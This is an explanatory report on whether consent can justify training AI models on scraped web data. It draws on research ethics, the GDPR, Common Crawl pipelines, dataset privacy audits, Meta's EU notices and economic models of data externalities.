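# Can consent license the training of AI models on web data?

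## What consent requires and how web text becomes training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, get most of their training text from the public web. Developers collect billions of pages, and in most cases nobody asked the author, the website's owner or the people the page describes. Developers use these pages for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of general text or images. During pretraining, a language model predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, repeating this process trillions of times.

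Critics object to training AI models on web data on two legal grounds, copyright and the protection of personal data. Underlying both is a moral objection that people should have a say in how others use their words and information about their lives. Online, people are usually given that say through notice-and-consent, the rule that someone's data may be used if they were told about the use and agreed to it. Developers answer that nobody could collect billions of agreements, and that learning from public text doesn't require them. Judging this dispute requires some idea of what consent does and whose consent would be needed to use a web page.

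### What consent does

Consent makes permissible what would otherwise wrong someone. A host's invitation, for example, makes someone a dinner guest rather than a trespasser. In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd writes that people who consent create rights for others and remove barriers to others' actions. Her review essay *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (2005) adds an example close to this report's subject, in which consent turns the commercial taking of a person's name and likeness into a biography.

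According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing a particular thing to them, described in a particular way. A patient who agrees to an examination has not thereby agreed to have it filmed for medical students. Similarly, someone who agrees to show a post to a forum's readers has not obviously agreed to any use of it in AI.

Consent also matters only where there is a claim to waive. In the encyclopedia's example, a patient on a waiting list may want the next available organ but has no right to it, so the hospital does not need that patient's consent to give it to someone else. The case for training without asking starts from the same point, since anyone may read a public page and learn from it, and on this view a model in training does the same thing faster. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog disagree in *The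 Great Scrape*. They argue that automated copying makes gathering and keeping information so easy that it differs in kind from one person reading one page, and they note that the US Supreme Court has recognised a privacy interest in public records that are hard to find in practice. The comparison with reading fits a published recipe much better than a named man's medical history.

Some of the reasons for requiring consent in medicine concern the body and apply poorly to text. Other reasons apply well to text, including that people usually judge their own interests better than strangers do, and that requiring consent keeps people from falling under the arbitrary control of those who know more.

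### What makes consent valid

Research ethics has the most developed account of consent. *The Belmont Report*, a 1979 statement of principles for research on human subjects that the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes, names three elements: information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must disclose the procedure, its purposes, its risks and its alternatives, and tell subjects that they can withdraw at any time. They must also check that subjects have understood. Consent is not voluntary if it is obtained through threats or through rewards so large that they distort judgment. Subjects must also have the capacity to decide. If a person lacks it, the report calls for permission from whoever is most likely to understand that person's situation and act in their interest.

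Data protection law has its own definition. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person, whom it calls the data subject. Consent under it must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short guide from the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains that these criteria are cumulative, so that missing one makes the consent invalid. It spells them out:

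- Freely given: the person can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. A website that hides its content until the visitor accepts cookies fails.
- Specific: each purpose needs its own consent, and a purpose such as "improving user experience" is too vague.
- Informed: the person learns beforehand who will process the data, what kind of data it is, for what purpose, and that they can withdraw.
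- Unambiguous: the person does something that clearly signals agreement. Silence, a pre-ticked box or scrolling down a page does not count.

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and consent to the use of health data or other sensitive data must be stated expressly. The European Union requires the organisation that uses the data to be able to show that the person consented.

Research ethics requires that the person understood what they agreed to, while the GDPR mainly requires that the organisation explained itself clearly, which is easier to satisfy. The GDPR is stricter about silence, because its consent is always opt-in and a person who says nothing has not consented. The EU's copyright rule on text and data mining is opt-out, so people may copy works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use.

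Philosophers disagree about whether silence can ever amount to consent. When a nurse approaches with a syringe and the patient does not protest, most people accept that the patient has agreed, because nurse and patient both know what the silence means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this case with laws that treat everyone as an organ donor unless they object. Defenders hold that such laws respect individual choice as long as objecting is easy. Critics say the silence is not real consent, because no shared convention gives it that meaning. On the web, whether silence counts as consent depends largely on who is silent. A newspaper that knows the EU rule and chooses not to reserve its rights has arguably made a decision, while a person who has never heard of web crawling has not.

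### From a forum post to a product

Suppose a woman posts about her brother's relapse on a forum for relatives of alcoholics, and gives his first name, town and employer. A company runs the forum, and neither sibling has dealt with it in person.

Some weeks later a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, requests the page. It may belong to an AI developer or to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose public archive of web pages is a main source of training data. A crawler that follows web conventions first reads robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator can ask named crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. Lawenda notes in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) that Common Crawl collects only the pages its crawler is allowed to fetch. The forum company controls its site's robots.txt. The sister cannot edit the file, and the brother may not know that the page exists.

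The copy then joins Common Crawl's archive, which holds over 300 billion pages by Common Crawl's count and which anyone can download for free. A single two-week crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). The archive's users include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, a trade-press account of an investigation by *The Atlantic* in November 2025.

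Raw web pages make poor training text, so developers filter them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives figures for this process. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They extracted the text and removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything that was not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, and removing exact and near copies cut that to 9.7 billion. They used software to sort the rest by topic and score it for quality, then drew on the result for their final mix. The mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% of them from Common Crawl's web pages.

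None of the steps that *Olmo 3* lists for these web pages concerns who wrote a page, whom it describes or what either would want, although its makers did remove documents with personal information from a separate pool of academic PDFs. The story of the brother's relapse passes if it is in English, of ordinary length and reasonably well written. When nearly identical text appears on several sites, the process keeps the version with the latest crawl date. If another site has republished the post, the text may therefore still go in even if the sister deletes the original and the forum blocks every crawler.

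During pretraining, the post, like each of billions of other documents, slightly changes the model's internal numbers. The developer then trains the model further, for instance to follow instructions, and puts it into a chatbot, a search engine or a service that other companies build on. By then, four or five organisations may have handled the text or a model trained on it. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, point out that companies deploying a model often have no access to its training data, so they could not ask the people concerned for consent even if they wanted to.

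Web datasets used for training have grown quickly. FineWeb, a cleaned English dataset built from Common Crawl, now holds more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). At roughly three quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 300,000 years to finish it. A single model can be trained on that much text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training on 20.7 trillion tokens of web pages, code, PDFs and synthetic text, with Common Crawl data up to October 2025.

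*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that all of Common Crawl up to 2023 contains 240 trillion tokens of extracted text before filtering. In its experiments, on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, all but the smallest models eventually did better on unfiltered text than on text from any of five filters. If that holds at full scale, developers will have a reason to filter less and will remove fewer posts like the sister's.

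### Three people to ask

The sister is the rightholder, the person or company that owns the copyright in a work. The forum company is the site operator, whoever runs a website and controls its settings. The brother is the data subject, the person a piece of data is about, whether or not they wrote or posted it.

Their claims do not overlap much. The sister can permit the copying of her sentences, but she cannot waive her brother's interest in keeping his illness private. The company can open or close its server to crawlers, which gives it practical control over text it did not write. Sometimes one person fills all three roles, as when someone writes about their own life on a site they run. Sometimes more than three people are involved, as with a group photograph or a long thread of replies.

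They may also want different things. The sister might be glad for her advice to reach other families through a chatbot. The company might block all crawlers because it hopes to sell its archive to an AI developer, and the brother, if anyone asked him, might want the story taken down entirely. Or the company might allow every crawler, while the sister objects to unpaid use of her writing and the brother, sober for years and used to speaking about it in public, does not mind. In either case, robots.txt records only the company's choice.

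Lawenda makes a related point about the opt-out in European copyright law. It assumes that the rightholder decides, but site owners often do not hold the rights in what they publish, and companies that supply website software or hosting often write robots.txt for thousands of sites at once. He calls the result delegated consent, a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users.

Other channels exist, but they serve the same parties. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee and Hong, 2025) examined DataComp, a dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions, and found that owners stated their wishes through copyright notices, watermarks, image metadata, terms of service and robots.txt. Data collectors did not entirely respect these wishes. All five channels are for whoever made the image or runs the site, and a person who merely appears in a photograph can use none of them. The courts have done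 little to help such people. Solove and Hartzog observe that most lawsuits over scraping are between companies, usually over property or contract, and that the people whose data was scraped rarely have anyone to represent them.

### The six conditions

Robots.txt is one consent mechanism among several; others include registries, collective licences and trusts. Six conditions decide whether a mechanism delivers consent to training:

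1. The right person decides: the one who holds the claim at stake, or someone with the authority to act for them.
2. That person knows that the data exists and that someone means to train on it.
3. They can foresee the use well enough to judge it.
4. They can refuse at a cost they can bear.
5. Developers obey the refusal.
6. They can withdraw later, and the withdrawal has an effect.

Most of these come directly from the older lists. The first covers capacity and the rules about who may decide for a child or for someone too ill to choose. The second and third divide up what research ethics calls information and comprehension, and the fourth is voluntariness. The sixth appears in both *The Belmont Report* and the GDPR, although whether a developer can remove a text's influence from a finished model is both a technical and a legal question.

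The fifth requirement is new. Medical ethics hardly needs to list it, because a patient who refuses an operation will know if the surgeon operates anyway, but a website owner who refuses a crawler usually has no way to find out what happened to the text.

How strictly to read the third condition is open to dispute. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that a person can agree to the first use of their data but cannot meaningfully agree to the countless outputs that may follow. That standard would be very hard to meet in medicine, where nobody is ever fully informed. Bioethicists generally accept consent to an early trial whose side effects nobody yet knows, and some hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. A reasonable reading requires that people be able to foresee the kind of use and its main risks. The requirement should be stricter when the stakes are higher, since *The Belmont Report*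 holds that the duty to ensure understanding grows with the risks. Consent to the use of the sister's lentil soup recipe requires much less understanding than consent to the use of her account of her brother's drinking.

The conditions do not rule out opt-outs. A person who knows about the planned use, understands it and could easily refuse may consent by saying nothing, at least morally, though the GDPR would not accept silence as consent.

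A mechanism that fails the test may still be fair, or lawful, on other grounds. The GDPR offers several legal bases besides consent. A law that made developers pay authors without asking them might treat those authors decently, and Solove and Hartzog, despite their criticism, would have the law encourage scraping in the public interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that an opt-out system for organ donation may be justified without any appeal to consent, because the benefit to the recipient is great and the harm to the dead far smaller. A developer who trains on the sister's post because the public gains more than the family loses must show both the gain and the loss, and cannot use the brother's silence as evidence of either.

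## Whether people can know that their data is in a training set

People can decide whether to allow a use of their data only if they know that someone has the data and intends to use it. Notice-and-consent relies on the company to tell them, usually through a privacy policy. Long before anyone trained a chatbot, scholars doubted that this worked, even for websites that people visited on purpose and that published a policy.

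### Privacy policies before AI

In the 2000s the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, hoped that companies would publish privacy policies and that consumers would read them and choose the sites with the best terms. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated how long that reading would take. The policies of the 75 most popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read. McDonald and Cranor used web-traffic figures to calculate that the average American internet user visited about 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, with low and high estimates of 181 and 304 hours. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which conflicts with its own table.) Across the country, that time would be worth about $781 billion a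 year, when the US online advertising market was worth $21 billion.

The estimate is based on people reading every policy in full, which hardly anyone does. McDonald and Cranor acknowledge that sites under one owner may share a policy, and that someone who worries only about credit card theft can skip most sites' policies. They also timed volunteers who skimmed a policy to answer a simple question, which lowered the estimate to 154 hours a year. Even a tenth of that is about two working days.

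Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argued that more reading time would not solve the problem. Under the prevailing approach, which he called "privacy self-management", the law gives people some rights, leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits of each use of their data, and treats their consent as legitimising almost anything. But too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each one separately. Much of the harm also comes from combining data that different organisations gathered over many years, so a person who judges each request on its own will miss it. Solove still thought self-management a necessary part of privacy law. The dilemma is that the obvious alternative, having the state decide which uses to allow, takes away people's choices even more directly. He was more pessimistic in the later *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, which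 compares relying on privacy rights to sending someone with a dagger to fight an army.

### What scraping removes

Even if few people read privacy policies, a visitor to a website can at least find one. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog argue that people whose data is scraped don't get even this, because scrapers tell them nothing before, during or after collecting it. The sister who posted about her brother's relapse has never visited the website of the company that runs the crawler, and probably doesn't know its name. Solove and Hartzog add that a right to withdraw consent or have data deleted is of little use against a company the person has never heard of.

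A developer would also find it hard to notify people. The forum company has the sister's email address, but the crawled page shows only her username. The brother has no account, and the page gives his first name, town and employer. If another site has copied the post, the developer may have the text without any link to the forum where she wrote it.

Developers also buy data, in which case the person's only relationship is with the seller. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used social media comments to track the harms that people attribute to AI, quotes a user who had only just learned of an online platform's deal with an AI company, after two years of training on users' posts. One comment can't show how common this is, but platforms can normally message their users, so the difficulty of finding them can't explain why this user didn't know.

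### The cost of telling everyone

Suppose a developer with a corpus of one billion pages tries to notify everyone concerned. Assume that one page in ten lists its author's email address and that each email costs a tenth of a cent to send. For each of the other pages, a worker paid $12 an hour spends five minutes finding the author. Also assume that half of all pages describe one private person besides the author, and that finding this person takes ten minutes.

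| Whom the developer contacts | Number | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with an address on the page | 100 million | $0.001 | $100,000 |
| Authors a worker must look up | 900 million | $1 | $900 million |
| Private people whom a page describes | 500 million | $2 | $1 billion |

The total is about $1.9 billion and 158 million hours of work, a year's employment for 79,000 people. Under the same assumptions, the cost for the 9.7 billion documents left in Olmo 3's data once copies were removed is about $18 billion.

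These figures are probably too high. Many pages share an author, and a developer could now have AI agents do the searching. At five cents a search, the 1.4 billion searches would cost $70 million, which a leading AI company could afford.

Even if searching is cheap, notifying people raises other problems. To notify the brother, the developer would have to work out who he is from a few details in his sister's post, which would create a record linking his name to a story about his drinking. If the agent picked the wrong man, it would send that story to a stranger. Reading the messages would also take time. At a minute each, 1.5 billion messages would take recipients 25 million hours to read, and every other developer would be sending its own.

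Writing to site operators is much easier. Common Crawl's August 2026 release averaged about 65 pages per domain, so a billion pages would come from roughly 15 million domains. At a dollar each, contacting them all would cost $15 million. The message about the relapse would go to the forum company, which could pass it on to the sister but has no way to reach her brother.

### What audits have found

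Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can check only the public datasets. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, the collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that Lee and Hong used to study how owners refuse. CommonPool's makers drew on Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and published a table of image links and captions, with a script that downloads the images and blurs faces by default.

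In April 2025 the auditors ran the script on a random sample of 12.8 million items, 0.1% of the collection. They used software to read text in the images and to flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers. The software often flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers, so the auditors checked flagged items by eye before counting them.

A keyword search for résumés and cover letters gave 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After removing illegible and obviously fake documents, the auditors had 805. They then searched for each person online and kept the 168 documents that matched a public profile or news article on at least three details, such as middle name, city and graduation year. Scaling up gives an estimate of between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of real, traceable people in the whole collection. This estimate is low because the search missed some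 résumés and the matching excluded anyone without a public profile.

Most of the 168 résumés included contact details, and some gave the person's religion, disability or criminal record. Some also gave contact details for referees or the names and birth dates of children. The job-seekers had chosen to write the résumés, but the referees and children had not. The auditors also found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition.

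To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues took 100,000 random items and compared the script's face detector with a commercial one from Amazon. They inspected the 1,445 images in which only Amazon's tool found a face, and 854 of them showed real people. That suggests the full collection contains 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of the missed faces were very small and would be hard to identify, though some were clear.

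The traceable résumés make up only about one item in 76,000, but they expose about as many people as live in a small city. The audit does not show that any company trained a commercial model on CommonPool, though CommonPool overlaps heavily with an older collection, LAION-5B, parts of which were used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

Hong and colleagues also found that deleting an original often doesn't remove the data. One image showed a US Social Security number on a military document. A social media account in the person's name had posted it, but CommonPool's copy came from a different image-hosting site, so deleting the post would not have affected that copy. More than a fifth of the links in the sample no longer worked in April 2025, but their captions remained in the published table.

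An audit like this shows the public that such data exists, but individuals can't learn from it whether theirs is included. A search engine for the dataset could let them check. The makers of LAION-5B offered one, partly so that people could find their own images and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues point out that strangers could also use it to look up other people. Finding an image did not guarantee its removal either. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for help, one of its makers answered that the website hosting the images was responsible. The search site is now offline.

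### Meta's messages to European users

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made the most serious attempt at individual notice. Unlike a scraper, it already had a way to reach every account holder. In April 2025, Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train its AI on adults' public posts and comments in the EU, as well as on people's conversations with its chatbot. It would not use private messages with friends and family, or public data from the accounts of people under 18. Users received notifications in the app and by email that explained what data Meta would use and linked to a form for objecting.

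Regulators had pushed for much of this. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), from the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU, Meta first told the commission of its plans in March 2024 and paused them that June after the commission raised concerns. By the time training began on 27 May 2025, Meta had notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, lengthened the notice period, simplified the form and explained how to make old posts private. Four days before training began, a court in Cologne refused to stop it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Users who objected did not have to give reasons.

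noyb (2025), a privacy group that opposes the training and was considering a class action against Meta, paid the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. About 73% had heard of Meta's plans from some source. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Young people were the least likely to remember Meta informing them, at 21% of those aged 16 to 30 against 48% of those over 60. Just 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training.

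noyb's interest in the result is a reason for some caution, and so is the method. People forget notifications, so more of them probably saw one than remembered it. The 7% figure is not a measure of how many would object, because people can be indifferent to something they don't actively want. noyb also estimated that at least 68 million EU users had never heard of the plans, which assumes that the rest of the EU resembles Germany. The finding that matters most here is harder to explain away. After two rounds of messages and heavy press coverage, about a quarter of the people surveyed said they had not heard of the plans.

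The messages could not reach everyone whose data Meta was using. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), from Hamburg's data protection authority, explains that an objection covers only the objector's own accounts. If a friend posts a photograph of someone who has objected, Meta may still train on it unless the friend objects too. The authority adds that Meta had already trained on public web pages and on data licensed from other companies, which may include data about people who have never had a Facebook account. They can object through a separate form that asks for more details and supporting documents. A commenter in *Move Fast and Mend Things* complained that another platform wanted screenshots showing that its AI had the person's information before it would consider an opt-out.

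Since nearly three quarters of users in the survey had heard of the plans, defenders of training could argue that anyone who posts in public today knows well enough that an AI company may train on the post, and needs no personal message. This argument is reasonable for new posts by adults who follow the news, but weaker for older material. Hong and colleagues looked up when an internet archive had first recorded the résumés they found. It had records for 70 of them, most of which were online before 2022, when few people outside the field had heard of generative AI. General awareness also doesn't help the brother, who may not know that his sister wrote about him.

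### Public notices in place of personal ones

European law normally requires a company to notify people individually when it uses their personal data, even if it got the data from someone else. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, the company has at most a month to tell people who it is, what data it holds, where the data came from, why it uses the data, and on what legal basis. This duty doesn't apply if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then protect them in other ways, including by making the information public.

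Solove and Hartzog report that lawyers disagree about whether a scraper can satisfy the GDPR by posting a general notice on its own website. The numbers above matter here because, as searching for addresses gets cheaper, it becomes harder to call the effort of notifying people individually disproportionate. A developer can still object that identifying everyone would itself invade people's privacy.

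Even where such a notice is lawful, an individual learns little from it. Solove and Hartzog point out that most people would not know whose website to check, and that each notice covers only one scraper out of many. On a general page about its training data, Meta lists public posts, licensed data and other public sources, and says that the datasets "may include information such as names". Nobody can tell from this whether their own name is in the data. The GDPR also lets people ask a company what it holds about them, but they must first suspect the right company, and the company must be able to find their data among billions of documents.

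The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for what the summary must cover. According to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a website that compiles the summaries, developers give the size of their data within broad bands, the date they stopped collecting it, and whether they used each type of source. Large companies must also list the top tenth of web domains by amount of content scraped, and small companies must list fewer.

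The domain list is the most useful part for an individual. The sister could check whether the forum is on it. If it is, she knows that the developer copied some of the forum's pages, though not whether her post was among them or survived filtering. If the forum is missing, it may be too small to appear. She could also look up the post's address in Common Crawl's public index, which would show whether the archive has a copy but not who has trained on it. Neither search could help her brother unless he knew about the forum.

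She would first have to find the summaries, and there is no central register of them. In December 2025, four months after the duty took effect, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. The situation had improved by August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty. By then the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, had assessed 39 summaries but could not find another 20 that it considered mandatory. Its researchers came across even the pages with Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summaries almost by accident, according to the group's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

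These summaries may do more good when organisations use them. Susser argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that privacy disclosures are valuable even if they fail as a basis for consent. Hong and colleagues could audit CommonPool only because its makers had published it. A regulator can compare a developer's summary with what the developer says elsewhere. A charity for families of alcoholics could search every new summary for the forums its members use, which few members would do themselves.

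## Whether people can foresee what a model will do with their data

Suppose a developer did reach the sister and asked to train on her post. She now knows that the data exists and who wants it, but she still has to decide whether to agree to the use. Notice-and-consent assumes that the developer can describe that use and she can judge her risks from the description.

### Stating a purpose in advance

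European data protection law turns this assumption into a duty known as purpose limitation. Under the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Machine learning is hard to reconcile with this duty. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, points out that the whole aim of machine learning is to discover patterns that people did not anticipate.

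The duty is manageable when a system has one purpose. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, gives the example of an organisation that collects photographs of trains with passengers on board to train software that measures crowding. Anyone in the photographs could understand that purpose. But the EU AI Act, as quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), defines general-purpose models by their competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". The developer of such a model has no list of uses to disclose, because other people will decide on most of them after training. One customer may use the model to draft eulogies and another to sort job applications.

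If a developer cannot name a model's uses, the CNIL requires it to name only the type of system and the capabilities it can reasonably foresee. The regulator would accept, for instance, a description of a large language model that can answer questions, write emails, reports and code, and translate, summarise and classify text. It would reject "development of a generative AI model" because that mentions no capabilities. It also recommends that developers name the riskiest capabilities they foresee and any functions they have excluded by design.

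The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) consulted on the same question in 2024 and received 46 responses. According to its *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*, developers and some law firms argued that open-ended uses make it hard to be explicit about the purpose at the training stage. Civil society groups and the creative industries said that "developing a model" is too broad a purpose, and some thought nobody could state a specific one at that point. The ICO maintained that collecting scraped data, developing a model and building an application on it are separate purposes, and that each needs explaining. It has not settled how much detail is enough for training, but it said it would consider publishing examples.

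If a statement met the CNIL's standard, the sister would learn what the model can do, but not how people will use it. She might read that a model can classify text without guessing that an employer will use it to rank applicants. Even so, she would know far more than someone who had read only that their posts may help to "improve our services". Pistilli and Trevelin mention the users of voice assistants, who agreed to recordings for roughly that purpose and learned years later that human contractors had been listening.

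### What a notice leaves out

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argued in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that a longer notice would not let people foresee what will happen to their data, because of what they call the transparency paradox. A notice must be simple for people to understand it, but a simple notice leaves out details that affect them, such as which companies receive the data, what they combine it with and what they infer from the combination. A notice that included all those details would confuse even expert readers. Barocas and Nissenbaum added that no notice can describe uses that nobody has thought of yet.

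They were writing about online advertising, and their argument is stronger against requiring a notice to describe everything than against a notice that describes only the main risks. A developer could tell the sister that its model will answer questions on almost any subject, and that it might repeat details from her post, including her brother's name, to strangers. She would understand that, and it covers what she is most likely to care about. She would not learn how likely the model is to repeat those details, or which companies will build products on it, and the developer may not know either.

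Pistilli and Trevelin think that no notice could enable people to foresee what a model will do with their data. They call this the scope problem, and illustrate it with a voice actor who provides recordings for a text-to-speech system and permits their use in narrating audiobooks. The trained system could also generate hate speech, a political endorsement or financial advice in the actor's voice. The actor agreed to none of this and could not have evaluated every sentence the system might produce.

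But the actor in this example did foresee the kind of use, and limited the permission to it. A company that lets the voice endorse a politician has broken the terms, and better foresight would not have prevented that. Contracts can address some of the problem. SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, has made agreements with two AI voice companies that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt how much protection these agreements offer.

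The example also involves a voice, which is unusually easy to recognise. Listeners will attribute a cloned voice to its owner, whereas most forum posts are among billions of others and leave no trace that a reader could connect to the writer. The scope problem is most serious for people whose voice, face, style or life story could still be recognisable after training. The brother could be one of them if the model memorises the post.

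Pistilli and Trevelin make a further argument, which they call the autonomy trap. Consent is supposed to give people control over their lives, but consenting to AI training may reduce the control they have later. They describe three ways in which this can happen:

- Systems that learn from a person's data shape how other people see that person.
- Predictions based on the data restrict the person's choices, as when a lender trains an algorithm on financial histories and then refuses credit to customers whom it rates as risky.
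- Imitations of someone's voice, writing or appearance do things that the person would never do.

Many valid choices limit later ones. A couple who take out a mortgage have less freedom for 25 years, and someone who publishes a memoir cannot make readers forget it. The trap therefore invalidates consent only if the person could not have foreseen the limit, which is the scope problem again. But the lending example also raises a problem that consent cannot solve even with perfect foresight, because a lender that has trained its algorithm on customers who agreed can use it to rate an applicant who refused.

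### What other people's consent reveals

Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority. Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to identify pregnant customers. A small number of customers had told Target they were pregnant by signing up for its baby shower registry. Analysts compared these women's purchases with everyone else's and found the products that set them apart. They could then look for the same pattern in other customers' records and estimate which of them were pregnant, even though those women had not disclosed it.

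Basic statistics can show how much one person reveals about another. Suppose the sister and the brother each have a score for some trait, such as how much they drink, scaled so that the average person scores 0 and the variance (a measure of spread) is 1. Let *r* be the correlation between the siblings' scores, where 0 means that knowing one doesn't help you predict the other and 1 means that they always match. Assume that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

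Before anyone discloses anything, the best guess for the brother's score is 0, and the variance of the error is 1. Once the sister discloses her score, *s*, the best guess becomes *r* × *s*, and the variance of the error falls to 1 + *r*² − 2*r*² = 1 − *r*².

| Correlation between the two | Variance left after one discloses | Typical error of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
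| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the sister's disclosure removes 64% of the uncertainty about her brother. If her score is 2, which is very high, the best guess for him is 1.6, and the chance that he drinks more than average rises from 50% to over 99%, even though he has disclosed nothing. The same arithmetic applies to Target, with a shopper's own purchases in place of the sister's score. The women on the registry supplied the correlation, *r*.

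The table also shows the limits of the argument. A correlation of 0.8 is very high for the habits of two siblings, and at 0.3 the disclosure reveals little. Adding more people improves the prediction only up to a point. If ten people each have a correlation of 0.5 with the brother and with one another, their scores together leave a variance of 0.55 in his, and a hundred such people leave about 0.5. What he does not have in common with them stays private, so his own refusal still protects that part.

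### Why informed people still give away too much

Economists call this kind of effect an externality, because some of the harm falls on people other than the one who makes the choice. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how it affects the price of data. The argument is easiest to follow in a simplified version that uses the two siblings and leaves out the random noise that the full model adds to shared data.

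Suppose that complete knowledge of either sibling's score is worth $100 to a company. The sister values her privacy at $50 and the brother values his at $180, and each loses privacy in proportion to the fall in the variance of the company's estimate of their score. If their scores were unrelated, the sister would sell, the brother would refuse, and both outcomes would be efficient. At a correlation of 0.8, the sister's sale takes away 64% of the brother's privacy, a loss of $115.20 for which nobody pays him. Refusing now protects only the other 36%, so he will sell for $64.80. His sale likewise takes away 64% of her privacy, so the company can offer her just $18. It ends up paying $82.80 for information that is worth $200 to it and whose disclosure costs the siblings $230.

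Both siblings would be better off if neither sold, and if they could commit to that together, the company would have no deal to offer. The last step in the story depends on each sibling expecting the other to sell, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can steer users towards the outcome it prefers. The brother would lose $115.20 even without that assumption, because the sister would sell for $50 whatever he did. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

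Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019), in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, reach a similar conclusion. In their model, a single platform must obtain consent and consumers fully understand what they are agreeing to, but the platform still collects too much sensitive information. Requiring an opt-in may not help if the platform can offer a discount to those who agree. Requiring the platform to charge everyone the same price reduces the harm, but if the externality is strong enough, collecting some kinds of data may need to be banned.

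Critics of consent can use these results to argue that better notices will not fix the problem, since the people in Choi and colleagues' model already have perfect ones. But Choi and colleagues also note that when sharing mostly benefits others, people who consider only their own privacy will share too little. Defenders of training would say that this describes the web well, because the author of a recipe or bug report loses almost nothing by sharing it, and each one slightly improves a model that millions of people use. Sharing can plausibly both harm and benefit others, and the balance probably depends on the text. For example, relatives' accounts of addiction help a model advise other families, but also help it guess from a stranger's messages that he drinks.

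Similarly, if a crime novelist refuses, a model trained on the work of crime novelists who consented can still write crime novels that compete with hers. Individual refusals do little about either problem, which is one reason some people propose that groups decide together. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), for example, proposes consent assemblies that would meet again as uses change.

### Consent to uses nobody can list

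Defenders of consent have a good answer to the scope problem, since consent to an early drug trial can be valid even though nobody yet knows the side effects. Pistilli and Trevelin themselves discuss Catherine Flick's proposal, which draws on the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill and treats consent as waiving particular expectations. On this view, the sister needs to know which protections she is giving up, but she doesn't need to imagine every output of a model. She could let a developer copy her post and train on it, while still expecting that its model will never name her brother.

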